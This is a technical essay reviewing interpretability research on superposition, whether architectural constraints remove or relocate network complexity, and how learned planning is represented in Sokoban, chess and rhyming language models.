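Another approach estimates the number of features per neuron from entropy. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), Bereska and colleagues train an SAE, calculate each feature's share p_i of the total activation, and define the effective number of features as

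F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

They then divide F by the number of neurons. Four equally active features in two neurons give F = 4, or two features per neuron. If one of the four accounts for 70% of the activation and the others for 10% each, F falls to about 2.6, although the layer still stores the same four features. Adding a fifth feature with a share of 0.1% to the four equal ones raises F by only 0.03. The measure can therefore show a change in the overall distribution of features, but it would barely change if a rare feature moved elsewhere. Errors in the SAE also affect F, which rises if the SAE splits one feature into two.

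Word identity can also confound these scores. Suppose a neuron fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money. It would count as monosemantic under a score based on the number of different words it fires on, but polysemantic under one that compares the surrounding texts. The same problem arises for outputs with the neuron that adds "John". A constraint that made neurons respond to particular words instead of broader meanings could improve the first score without changing the second. Researchers can distinguish responses to words from responses to meanings by testing each neuron on the same word with different meanings and on different words with the same meaning.

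inneratom-ai found a related confound in mixture-of-experts models. Expert neurons seemed unusually selective because their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens. In two models, sorting the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent clarity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens before measuring the neurons.

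Noise can also hide real differences. Shi and colleagues describe an audit that repeated SAE scores with three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 versions of the scores distinguished between types of SAE better than chance. A small difference between one constrained model and one ordinary model could easily be due to chance in training.

### A before-and-after protocol

A convincing test would begin with several pairs of models. Both models in a pair would start from the same weights and train on the same text, but only one would have the constraint. If the constraint raises the loss, the test also needs a smaller ordinary model with the same loss as the constrained one. The first comparison shows how much the constraint reduces performance, and the second shows whether the constrained model is easier to understand than an ordinary model of equal ability. The models in the second comparison should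 match on rare abilities as well as average loss.

The researchers would then describe the neurons in every model by the same method, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They would draw examples evenly from all activation levels and record activations before and after any normalization, because the raters in the SoLU test saw only strong activations recorded before normalization. They would apply equally thorough methods to the attention heads, the residual stream and any other part that the constraint doesn't apply to. Networks with random weights would show how high each score can be without any learned structure.

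Next, they would stop revising the descriptions and test them on unfamiliar inputs. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the choice of prompts matters because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in new situations. If a description was devised from English news, they might check it on legal contracts, computer code and text in another language. Testing on new inputs also guards against circuits that fit only the examples used for pruning.

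Finally, they would delete whatever the descriptions fail to predict, and then measure the rise in loss. Suppose an ordinary and a constrained model both have a loss of 3. The table shows how much the loss might rise after deleting the unexplained part in different places.

| Model | MLP neurons | Everything else | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Constrained, first possible result | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
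| Constrained, second possible result | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The first result would suggest that the complexity moved, because the neurons became clearer while the unexplained part elsewhere came to matter more. The second result is a drop in the total that remains unexplained. Some hidden complexity has probably gone if the constrained model has the same width and uses the same compute, but if it is eight times wider, the designers may have used the extra width to make the complexity visible.

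The deletion has to be done carefully because it can create unusual activations, which can damage a model's performance even if the deletion removes nothing the model uses. One remedy is to replace the unexplained part with one from another passage, which keeps its size and shape typical. The researchers could also test whether the constraint moved a single feature, such as chess, into the unexplained part. They would delete that feature from the unexplained part of both models and delete a random pattern as a control.

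## Whether a constraint can remove complexity

Measurements like these could show what happened to the complexity of one pair of models. How much complexity any constraint could remove depends partly on how much information the network must store. A network that gives a million different answers has to store whatever those answers depend on, however its designers arrange that information.

### Required and added complexity

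The required complexity of a task, at a given level of performance, is the length of the shortest program that performs that well. Suppose a model has to recall 1,000 people's phone numbers, each made of seven random digits. Each number takes about 23.3 bits, so almost no such list can be produced by a program much shorter than 23,300 bits. If a constraint leaves the network less room than that, the network cannot store all the numbers.

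Added complexity is whatever else the network contains. It includes interference and the computation that corrects it, redundant copies of a calculation, and neurons that mix features by accident. A constraint can remove all of this without harming performance. The network that stopped memorising 10,000 sums and learned to carry digits lost only this added complexity.

Necessary complexity is hard to distinguish from unnecessary complexity because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every task. Researchers can prove that some of a network's complexity was unnecessary by producing a smaller network that does equally well, but they usually can't prove that the remaining complexity is required. The shortest program may also be hard to follow, so a constraint that makes a network smaller won't necessarily make it easier to understand.

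### The case for relocation

Training strongly pushes a network to use every neuron. If a network of fixed size benefits from storing more features than it has neurons, then limiting each neuron to one feature should either worsen the network's predictions or move the extra features elsewhere. Adding neurons may help only for a while, because a wider network could use them to learn more distinctions. Each finer distinction lowers the loss a little, so there may be no natural limit to the number of useful features.

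The SoLU models fit this argument well, because they regained their lost performance only with a LayerNorm that could reintroduce superposition. Elhage and colleagues took this as some evidence that there is "no free lunch".

But the argument assumes that the ordinary network needed all of its complexity. Polysemanticity can arise incidentally even when neurons are plentiful, and some toy networks became mostly monosemantic without an increase in loss. In such cases the polysemanticity wasn't useful to the network, so the training objective did not favor recreating it elsewhere.

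### The case for removal

Barez and colleagues write that superposition in deep networks is a consequence of "architectural permissiveness" and is not inevitable. Ordinary architectures don't limit how features may overlap, so training produces features that do. On this view, designers can prevent superposition instead of untangling it afterwards. Elhage and colleagues hoped that many architectures might perform about equally well but differ greatly in how easy they are to understand. If so, designers could choose one that is easier to understand without losing much performance.

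A permissive architecture explains why superposition can occur, but not why it lowers the loss. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, a penalty on activations removed superposition only by making the network drop features. A stricter architecture can certainly remove superposition, but the network may not keep all its features.

The loss function can also cause superposition. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports on a toy network that has to compute 100 features with fewer than 100 neurons. Trained on squared error, the network learned half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest. When the same architecture was trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well by sharing neurons between features. The fourth power penalizes large errors much more heavily, so ignoring a feature is no longer worthwhile.

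### The case for payment

A small network in superposition may be approximating a much wider one in which every feature has its own neuron. If designers build the wider network, they can see the same computation without overlapping features.

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) widened networks without adding nonzero weights. In their simplest example, a network receives 32 on-or-off inputs in eight groups of four, and has to answer "yes" if all four inputs in at least one group are on. A network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. The researchers then split each neuron in two, divided its incoming weights between the halves, and deleted the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights the same. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when they kept each group's inputs together, and to 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random.

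Random splitting helps because two groups can interfere with each other only where a single neuron receives the inputs of both. By the paper's estimate, halving the inputs to each neuron makes such collisions about 128 times rarer when each group has four inputs. The gains were smaller when the original network had more neurons, and they grew with the number of groups in the task, up to a point.

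However, the original network could have been simpler without extra neurons, because eight neurons are enough for eight groups. A neuron with a weight of 1 from each of its four inputs and a bias of −3 is active only when all four are on. Training had therefore added complexity that the task did not require, and the extra width made a better solution easier to find. Kong and colleagues also tested small image classifiers but no transformers.

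### A lower limit on size

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) calculates how small a network can be if it has to compute many features at once. Its main example is a layer that computes ANDs of features, such as the AND of "French" and "legal", which is present only when both features are.

The lower limit comes from counting. If one architecture must be able to perform any task in a family by changing only its weights, two tasks with different answers need different weights. In a family of F tasks, almost all need weights that take at least log₂ F bits to write down. For m′ ANDs, log₂ F grows at least in proportion to m′ log m′. If every weight has a fixed number of bits and the weights form square matrices, the number of neurons must grow at least in proportion to √(m′ log m′).

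For example, 2,000 input features form 1,999,000 possible pairs. Suppose the task is to compute the ANDs of one million particular pairs and output them in a particular order. Counting all such tasks shows that most require at least about 20.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is 2.56 million weights, enough to fill a square matrix for 1,600 neurons.

| Layout | Neurons | Information needed |
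|---|---|---|
| Smallest that the counting argument allows | 1,600 | 20.5 million bits |
| One neuron per AND | 1,000,000 | 20.9 million bits |

The second layout is completely readable. Its description lists each neuron's two inputs, using 20.9 bits per neuron. The layout has 625 times as many neurons as the minimum but takes only about 2% more information to describe. Stored as an ordinary matrix, it would need two billion weights, nearly all of them zero. In this task, readability requires a much wider network and more computing but adds almost nothing to the length of the description.

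Adler and Shavit also show how to build such networks with a number of neurons proportional to √m′ log m′, not far above their lower limit, if only a few input features are active at once. Storing features takes far fewer neurons than computing them, since a number proportional to log m′ can be enough to represent m′ features.

The lower limit applies to most tasks in the family, but a particular task may fall below it. For example, "all pairs whose numbers are both even" is a short description of a very long list of ANDs. Language contains many such regularities as well as arbitrary facts, and nobody knows the proportions, so we can't use the limit to determine how complex a language model must be.

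In the example, the fixed order of the outputs accounts for 18.5 million of the 20.5 million bits, so 2.0 million would be enough if any order were acceptable. But a readable description could then shrink just as much, because a table with one yes-or-no entry for each possible pair also takes 2.0 million bits.

The counting argument holds whether or not a network uses superposition. It limits how far anyone can compress a network, but it does not show that a network of a given size must be tangled.

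### How shared neurons compute

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, describe a layer from which one can read the AND of every possible pair of inputs. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and computes

ReLU(number of its inputs that are on − 1)

so it is active when at least two of them are on. To read "A and B", one averages the neurons that receive both. Suppose there are three, and they receive A, B and C; A, B and D; and A, B and E. If A and B are on, all three neurons output 1, and the average is 1. If A and C are on instead, only the first neuron outputs 1, and the average is ⅓ when it should be 0. With 100 neurons that receive both A and B, of which five also receive C, this error would fall to 0.05.

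Many neurons help compute each pair, and each of those neurons also helps compute many other pairs. If only a fixed number of the m inputs are on at once, the required width grows only as a power of log m. This is consistent with the limit that Adler and Shavit found, because computing all the pairs is a single task. The neurons don't have to encode which pairs are wanted, since the averages that read them hold that information.

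The saving may be small or absent in networks of realistic size. One version of the proof uses a width proportional to (log m)⁸/ε², where m is the number of inputs and ε is the largest error allowed. With natural logarithms, a constant factor of 1 and an error of 0.1, a layer for 1,000 inputs would have about 500 million neurons. Using a separate neuron for every pair of inputs would take only 499,500. Under these assumptions, the construction saves neurons only above about 400,000 inputs. Better constructions may save neurons with fewer inputs, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

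Interference also builds up across consecutive layers of this kind, so Hänni and colleagues alternate them with layers that only reduce the errors. A circuit with L steps then takes 2L layers, and a network of width d can imitate a circuit of width d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. By that formula, a network with 10,000 neurons per layer could imitate a circuit of width one million. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), the construction by Adler and Shavit can imitate circuits of width close to d² because it rounds the features after every stage.

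The error-correcting layers, which make up half of the network's depth, are needed only because the features overlap. A network wide enough to give each feature its own neuron could be built without them. The extra width would therefore remove some of the network's complexity rather than only making it visible.

Real networks may not work like this. The proofs assume features that are either on or off, with few on at once, and Hänni and colleagues say their whole view of computation in networks may be confused. They also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights usually contains all the pairwise ANDs in readable form. A researcher who finds "French and legal" in some unconstrained part of a network has therefore not shown that a constraint moved it there, or even that training put it there.

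### The information in a wiring pattern

A count of nonzero weights can also give a misleading idea of how simple a network is. Suppose a network has a billion possible weights, of which a million are nonzero. Before anyone can use the values of those weights, they have to know where they are. The number of ways to choose the positions is

C(10⁹, 10⁶) ≈ 2^(11.4 million)

so naming the positions takes about 11.4 bits per nonzero weight. If each value takes 16 bits, the wiring pattern makes up about 42% of the description. A dense network with a million weights needs only the values, because every position is in use.

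| Network | Positions | Values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ weights, all nonzero | 0 | 16 million bits | 16 million bits |
| 10⁸ possible weights, 10⁶ nonzero | 8.1 million bits | 16 million bits | 24.1 million bits |
| 10⁹ possible weights, 10⁶ nonzero | 11.4 million bits | 16 million bits | 27.4 million bits |

Some of these patterns are equivalent, because reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change what the network computes. That makes little difference here. If the billion weights formed two square matrices around one hidden layer, the layer would have about 22,000 neurons, and ignoring their order would save only 0.3 bits per nonzero weight.

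Widening a weight-sparse transformer while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives training more possible connections to choose from, and so more room to store information. This may be one reason the wider models in Gao and colleagues' study made better predictions and had smaller circuits. A smaller circuit still helps the person reading it, but some of the information that the weights' values used to hold may now be in the choice of connections. That choice is easier to inspect than a hidden feature, because anyone can list the nonzero weights.

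The figures are upper limits on what the pattern could contain, and training may use much less. Kong and colleagues' experiment helps separate the effect of information in the wiring from the effect of width. A random split puts almost no information about the task into the wiring, yet it raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. Keeping each group's inputs together, which builds knowledge of the task into the wiring, added another 10.7 points.

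### Two ways to remember names

A network can store information compactly without superposition. In 2026, researchers built two small networks by hand to recognise the names of eight famous athletes. Each network receives a first name and a last name, and should accept pairs that belong together, such as "Serena Williams", and reject those that don't, such as "Serena Messi".

The first network has six neurons and uses superposition, so no neuron stands for a single athlete. One can describe it by giving each athlete a three-digit code of zeros and ones, such as 101 for Serena Williams and 100 for Lionel Messi. For each digit, one neuron takes input from the names with a 1 in that place, and another from the names with a 0. A neuron is active only if it receives both the first and the last name. In "Serena Williams", the two names have the same code, so they activate three neurons, enough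 to pass. In "Serena Messi", the codes match in only two places, so the names activate two neurons and fail.

The second network has only two neurons. It gives each first name a different score and the matching last name the negative of that score, for example 1 for "Serena", −1 for "Williams", 2 for "Lionel" and −2 for "Messi". One neuron computes ReLU(s) and the other ReLU(−s), where s is the sum of the two scores. A correct pair adds up to zero, so neither neuron is active. "Serena Messi" adds up to −1, which activates the second neuron, and the network rejects it. This works for any number of pairs, as long as no name belongs to two of them.

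The second network's layer has fewer neurons than facts, but it doesn't store a separate feature for each athlete, so a search for eight overlapping directions would not find them. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) argues more generally that several mechanisms can explain why a layer is much narrower than its number of features, so counting dimensions does not identify computation in superposition.

Both designs can grow to a million pairs, and so can a design with a separate neuron for each pair.

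| Design for a million name pairs | Neurons | In superposition? | Information in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per pair | 1,000,000 | No | About 40 million bits |
| Codes and votes | 40 | Yes | About 40 million bits |
| Scores that cancel | 2 | No | About 40 million bits |

All three designs need a label of about 20 bits for each of the two million names. The label is a neuron's position in the first design, a code in the second and a score in the third. Matching a million first names with a million last names takes at least 18.5 million bits. Cutting the number of neurons from a million to two therefore moves the required information into the precise values of the weights without removing any of it.

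The two-neuron network's output indicates whether a pair is correct but not who the person is, so a later layer could not use it to recall the athlete's sport. The pattern of active neurons in the first network identifies the athlete, so a language model that has to do more than accept or reject a name may need something like that network. When the researchers trained a six-neuron network on the original task, it used a mixture of both methods.

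### Searching for a short description

If an ordinary network contains a simple computation in a tangled form, researchers might be able to recover that computation without constraining the network. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a search for the shortest accurate description of a network's weights. Describing every neuron separately would be accurate, but needlessly long if many neurons jointly perform one simple computation.

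They write the network's full list of weights θ as a sum of components,

θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

where each component is a list of the same length as θ. For each input, the method estimates how much every component affects the output, runs the network with only the most important ones, and adjusts the components until the outputs match those of the original. It also penalises components that read or write many independent directions. Without a rule of this kind, the whole network could count as a single component, and the search would have explained nothing.

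A component can span several neurons and layers. A model might store the fact that the sky is blue in small changes to weights across the network, and the method could still treat these changes as one component. In principle, it could therefore find a mechanism wherever a constraint had moved it. In toy networks with known mechanisms, Braun and colleagues recovered features in superposition, individual functions from a network with fewer neurons than functions, and functions spread over two or more layers.

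*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a version that needs less compute, and Bushnaq and colleagues extended it to the four-layer language model whose attention heads they studied. It takes about 1,400 bits to specify which pieces are needed for a typical token. With all the pieces switched on, the model's loss was only 0.01 higher than the original's. The loss rose much more with only the needed pieces on, so that increase comes mostly from leaving out pieces that still contribute a little, and hardly any of it comes from weights that the pieces fail to cover.

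The search for a short description can create polysemantic parts. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some parts contributed to two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the part's direction and the other when it pointed the opposite way. Two rarely used mechanisms can sometimes share one part without lengthening the description of any single input. They therefore added a penalty on parts that the model needs often, which favors splitting them.

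Researchers could also use this method to compare matched models, by checking whether the constrained model needs fewer pieces or just as many in other places. The comparison would work only if the decomposition were equally accurate for both models. That would be hard to achieve, because a determined search for harmful combinations can still break the method.

### Does required complexity have to be hard to read?

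The counting argument proves that a network cannot shrink indefinitely without losing some of its abilities. The constructions prove that networks can use shared neurons to compute many sparse features, but this introduces errors that take extra steps to correct. Neither result is about readability. In the example with a million ANDs, a plain list of pairs contains all the required information and is nearly the shortest possible description.

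Some abilities may still have no readable solution of a practical size. For example, any program that recognises sarcasm as well as a language model might have to be either hard to read or enormous. Nobody has proved this for any such ability, and a proof would need a mathematical definition of "readable", which researchers don't have. The relocation argument is therefore strongest when the original network has little spare capacity and the designer keeps its size and performance fixed. It is much weaker when the designer is willing to make the network wider.

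A network can be too large to read in full even if every part of it is perfectly readable. Checking the million ANDs in one layer of a small hypothetical network would take someone more than eleven days at one per second. In a larger network, they would have to search for particular mechanisms instead of reading everything, so they would need to know what those mechanisms look like.

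## Where a learned search would be stored

Nobody has fully worked out an example of a learned search in a large language model, but one can list the parts such a search would need and guess how a network would store each one. The puzzle game Sokoban is a simple example. The player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

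### The parts of a search

A search starts from the current state, generates candidate actions, predicts their outcomes, evaluates those outcomes by some objective, and selects an action. In the toy models, frequent and important features tended to get their own dimensions, while rare ones shared. If the same holds for a network that plays Sokoban, it might store its search roughly like this:

| Part | Example | How often it is active | Importance to the loss | Likely storage |
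|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | Where the walls, boxes and targets are | On every input | High | Own dimensions |
| Candidate actions | "Push this box left from here" | Each one rarely | Low for each one | Shared dimensions |
| Predicted outcomes | "The box would then be in the corner" | Each one rarely, but the rule for predicting them at every step | Low for each one, high for the rule | Shared dimensions, with the rule in the weights |
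| Evaluation | How promising a push is | At every step | High | Own dimensions |
| Selection | Which push wins | At every decision | High | Own dimensions |
| Objective | All boxes on targets | Always, without changing | High | The weights |

These entries are inferences from the toy models, not measurements. The last one is based on the fact that the objective in Sokoban never changes. A feature with a constant value needs no dimension, because a bias or a fixed weight can have the same effect. A network could therefore search with the same objective on every input without any activation representing it. An objective is more likely to appear in the activations if it varies, as when a model has to find the cheapest flight for one user and the fastest for another.

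### Dedicated or shared dimensions

If a network searches on most inputs, the search procedure is frequent and important, which favours giving it dedicated dimensions. Errors from interference also build up over repeated steps. If interference spoils one step in a hundred, a calculation with 20 steps in a row is right only 82% of the time, and one with 50 steps about 60%. A network can correct errors between steps, but in the construction by Hänni and colleagues the correcting layers take up half of the depth, leaving fewer layers for the search itself.

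The plans themselves are too numerous for a network to give each one its own dimension. A chessboard has 4,096 combinations of a start square and an end square, which gives about 69 billion sequences of three moves. Most are illegal, and each of the others matters in very few positions, so the network loses little by letting them overlap. It also loses little by overlapping goals that rarely come up. If a language model searches only when given a certain kind of puzzle, it rarely uses the search procedure, and the toy models suggest that the whole procedure could be in superposition too.

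A network that searches often seems most likely to store the procedure its searches share in dedicated dimensions, and the particular plans and goals in superposition. An auditor might then fairly easily find the step that compares options, but would have to decode overlapping features to learn which options the network was comparing.

### Does a search form a separate module?

All this assumes that a learned search has distinct parts. The forum post *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that it probably won't in transformers and similar networks. It compares such a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move, who has no time to explore a tree of moves and relies on rules of thumb shaped by years of slower analysis. On this view, researchers should expect a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like elements, and no clear point at which a network starts to search.

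The main argument is that networks have limited depth. A network with n layers can only do a fixed number of steps, and n steps of a textbook search might work less well than good heuristics. An ordinary transformer also can't reuse a layer, so it would need a copy of the search step in each of several layers, which wastes space. Superposition lets a network do many things at once, including several steps of a plan. The post predicts that networks trained on mazes or chess will not repeat one clean procedure, and that a language model will use different circuits for chess and Go even though the same search algorithm could play both. It makes an exception for networks with more recurrence, which can apply the same weights repeatedly.

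One commenter replied that superposition supports the idea of a learned search. If superposition lets a network do so much at once, the network has room for a copy of the search step in every layer, especially if the search lowers the loss on many tasks. The commenter also expected a network to learn the standard step-by-step method for packing the most valuable items under a weight limit, if it had enough layers for the steps. Another commenter agreed that textbook tree search was unlikely, but expected general problem-solving circuits that many parts of the network could use.

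### Plans in a Sokoban network

The clearest evidence comes from a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network with only 1.29 million parameters. The post makes an exception for recurrent networks. The DRC learned Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. Its three layers run three times before each move, and it solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move.

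*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to look for plans in an agent's activations. Each probe used the activations at a single square to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. These probes did much better than probes given only the board, and adding the activations at neighbouring squares hardly helped. The plan was therefore linear and localised by square, although all three layers contained it. The decoded plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they became more accurate when the network had extra time.

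To check whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They then tried to make the agent take the long one by adding the probe's directions to the activations. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90–99% of cases for the agent's own route and 56–81% for a box's route. Random directions of similar size worked in at most 34% of cases.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguish a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which compares the value of several plans. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But they could not find a representation of each plan's value, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search in this sense.

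A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), a team with several of the same researchers, examined the network's weights and came to a different conclusion in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels. A channel holds one number for each square, so it works like a neuron that the network repeats across the board. Twenty channels each represented future box movements in one direction, ten did the same for the agent, and 29 combined several directions. The researchers could read most of the plan directly from these 59 channels, without a probe. They could not label 21 of the other channels.

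Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

The weights between these channels carry out most of a search:

- Some weights start paths at the boxes and targets, and others extend each path by one square at a time. The second group encodes where a push would move a box, so it works as part of a model of the game.
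- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
- If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. When the researchers cut the connections between two such channels, both paths stayed active.

Four other networks trained from different starting weights had similar mechanisms. Multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 let the original network solve a level on a 40 × 40 grid, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 grids.

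Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. The evidence that it generates, evaluates and selects paths is strong. The 2024 probe may have missed the evaluation because it looked for the value of a plan, whereas the network compares directions square by square. The evidence for an explicit objective is weaker. The researchers interpret the strength of a path as its value, but unlike the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step, path strength doesn't reflect length. The agent tends to take short routes because a short path connects a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. Some channels represent where the targets are, but the goal of getting boxes onto them seems to be built into the weights, as one would expect for an objective that never changes.

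This network needs to plan on nearly every input, so the toy models would predict dedicated neurons for planning. It is also an unusually easy case because the network has a separate copy of every channel for each square of the board. Plans for different squares therefore don't have to share neurons, whereas plans in a language model might have to.

### Look-ahead in transformers

Transformers without recurrence are a better test of the argument that search will be messy. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* proposed training small language-model-like transformers to find the shortest path through mazes, because researchers already understand mazes and their solutions well. The post reported no results. Brinkmann and colleagues found an interpretable reasoning algorithm in a small transformer trained to find paths in trees. But Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) point out in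 *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that this network's task was simple and artificial, and that a single algorithm could solve it.

Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a transformer with an external tree search. They switched off the search and examined only the transformer, which has 15 layers and treats each square of the board as a token. The transformer was trained to imitate the full program's choices, so it did better in training when it predicted what a search would find.

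"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests a transformer on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version didn't. Each solution has at least three moves: the player's, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move. To find where the transformer stores the third move, the paper changes each position slightly and copies activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, copying the activations at the square where the third move ends reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the square where the first move ends, copying at the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

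One attention head often carries information from the end square of the third move back to the end square of the first. Blocking this single connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe that multiplies the activations of pairs of squares predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when applied to a network with random weights. The plan is localised on particular squares, but the probe decodes it from a relation between squares, which a linear probe on one square could miss.

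Leela has 78 attention heads that follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks, and they are spread fairly evenly over its layers. This is roughly what *Clarifying mesa-optimization* would predict for a network that can't reuse a layer, but it also supports the commenter who thought copies could be worthwhile.

Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether the transformer compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the transformer processes several possible lines, and information up to seven moves ahead, though this depends strongly on the position.

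Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, rewrote the attention and MLP layers of a newer Leela network as sparse features. They identified the 100 features that mattered most for each of the network's two top-ranked moves. The two sets overlapped by 7% on average, compared with 0.2% for random features. The network thus seems to process candidate moves largely in parallel. Some of the separation may arise because the moves start from different squares, since the overlap rose to 14% when both started from the same square.

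These features didn't correspond well to neurons. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature or neuron responded to one thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. MLP features averaged 4.15 and MLP neurons 2.05. Some features were also spread across layers. In one position, three attention features in layers 1, 7 and 8 all signalled that a bishop controlled the square where White could give checkmate. Blocking the bishop's contribution to all three lowered the probability of the mating move only from 28.8% to 23.4%. Subtracting twice the strength of each feature lowered it to 0.7%, but this reverses the signal instead of just removing it, so the drop probably overstates how much the network depends on these features.

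Lin and colleagues also found features that are active across the whole chessboard when Leela rates the current position as very good or very bad. These are a kind of evaluation, but the study doesn't show that the network uses them to compare future positions. None of these chess studies found an explicit objective in the look-ahead.

Even a working look-ahead may not determine the final move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela would choose after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer gave the right move but the final output did not. The look-ahead found by Jenner and colleagues worked much as usual in these puzzles, but late layers shifted towards safer moves. Steering the network away from safety-related features recovered the right move in 71.7% of cases.

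Leela has a separate output that predicts who will win. In 97% of these puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the chosen one. The researchers found this by running the network on each resulting position, so it doesn't show that the network compared the two positions when it chose its move. Still, the result means that someone who found Leela's look-ahead and its evaluation could predict the wrong move.

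### Planned rhymes in language models

The best-known example of planning in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model often ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. They could also make the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme, by inserting a feature for that word.

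Each of these planned words is a feature with a direction, so the plan was represented linearly, at a particular token. The model seems to have had more than one candidate word, but the experiment didn't show how the model chose between them or identify an objective such as "find a word that rhymes and makes sense".

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token near the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme of the second line about as reliably as the models normally rhyme, except in the models worst at rhyming. It also changed words before the rhyme. They conclude that planning is universal among these models.

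However, the edit often worked best at the last word of the first line. Changing the representation of that word may only change what the model has to rhyme with, and the model could still search for a rhyme only at the end of the second line. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) therefore tested the last word and the line break separately. In the largest models of three families, a linear probe could predict the coming rhyme from the line break. But copying activations at the line break from a text with another rhyme had a clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B, where up to 63% of the new lines took on the other rhyme. The other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, kept relying on the last word.

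In Gemma, five attention heads in two layers copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break, the single token where the plan is stored. Replacing any one head's output had no measurable effect, but replacing the part that all five copy had 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break. Replacing the outputs of MLP layers had no effect. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the 90% figure is uncertain.

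Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter test in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The model's internal representation of a planned word must cause the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" over "a" because the next word will be "accountant". Only the model with 14 billion parameters did this reliably. Switching off its features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening the same features in smaller models often corrected their mistakes.

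The features for planned words seemed to be the model's ordinary features for those words, so an active "accountant" feature alone doesn't show whether the model is planning to say the word or has just read it. This fits the idea that the contents of a plan can share dimensions with the rest of the model's knowledge.

The same models rarely prepared for a rhyme. They often stored the sound at the end of the first line and retrieved it near the end of the second, but steering them to a new rhyme did not clearly produce a more suitable line. They also used different mechanisms to choose an article and to find a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning in these models is piecemeal and depends on the model's size, the task's difficulty and frequency, and how much the task affects the loss. This supports the prediction in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* that different tasks will use different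 circuits. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning may face more pressure to plan, because they must continue from the words they have already generated, whereas ordinary training supplies the correct preceding words.

### What constraints would do to a search

Nobody appears to have trained any of these planning networks with an interpretability constraint, so this part is inference.

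If the neurons that run a search are strongly active whenever it runs, then in a SoLU layer they could suppress a superposed plan just when the network has to use it. Training would then favor giving common plans their own neurons, or carrying plans outside the MLP layers. Gemma already uses attention to carry its planned rhyme to the line break, and a constraint on MLP neurons would not prevent this.

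A limit on the number of active neurons should restrict how many candidates a network can hold at once. The limit might have little effect on a network like the Sokoban agent, whose candidates are on different squares, because it could apply to each square separately. A language model that holds several possible rhymes at one token would be more restricted. The model might narrow to one rhyme earlier, or represent different rhymes with different activation levels of the same neuron.

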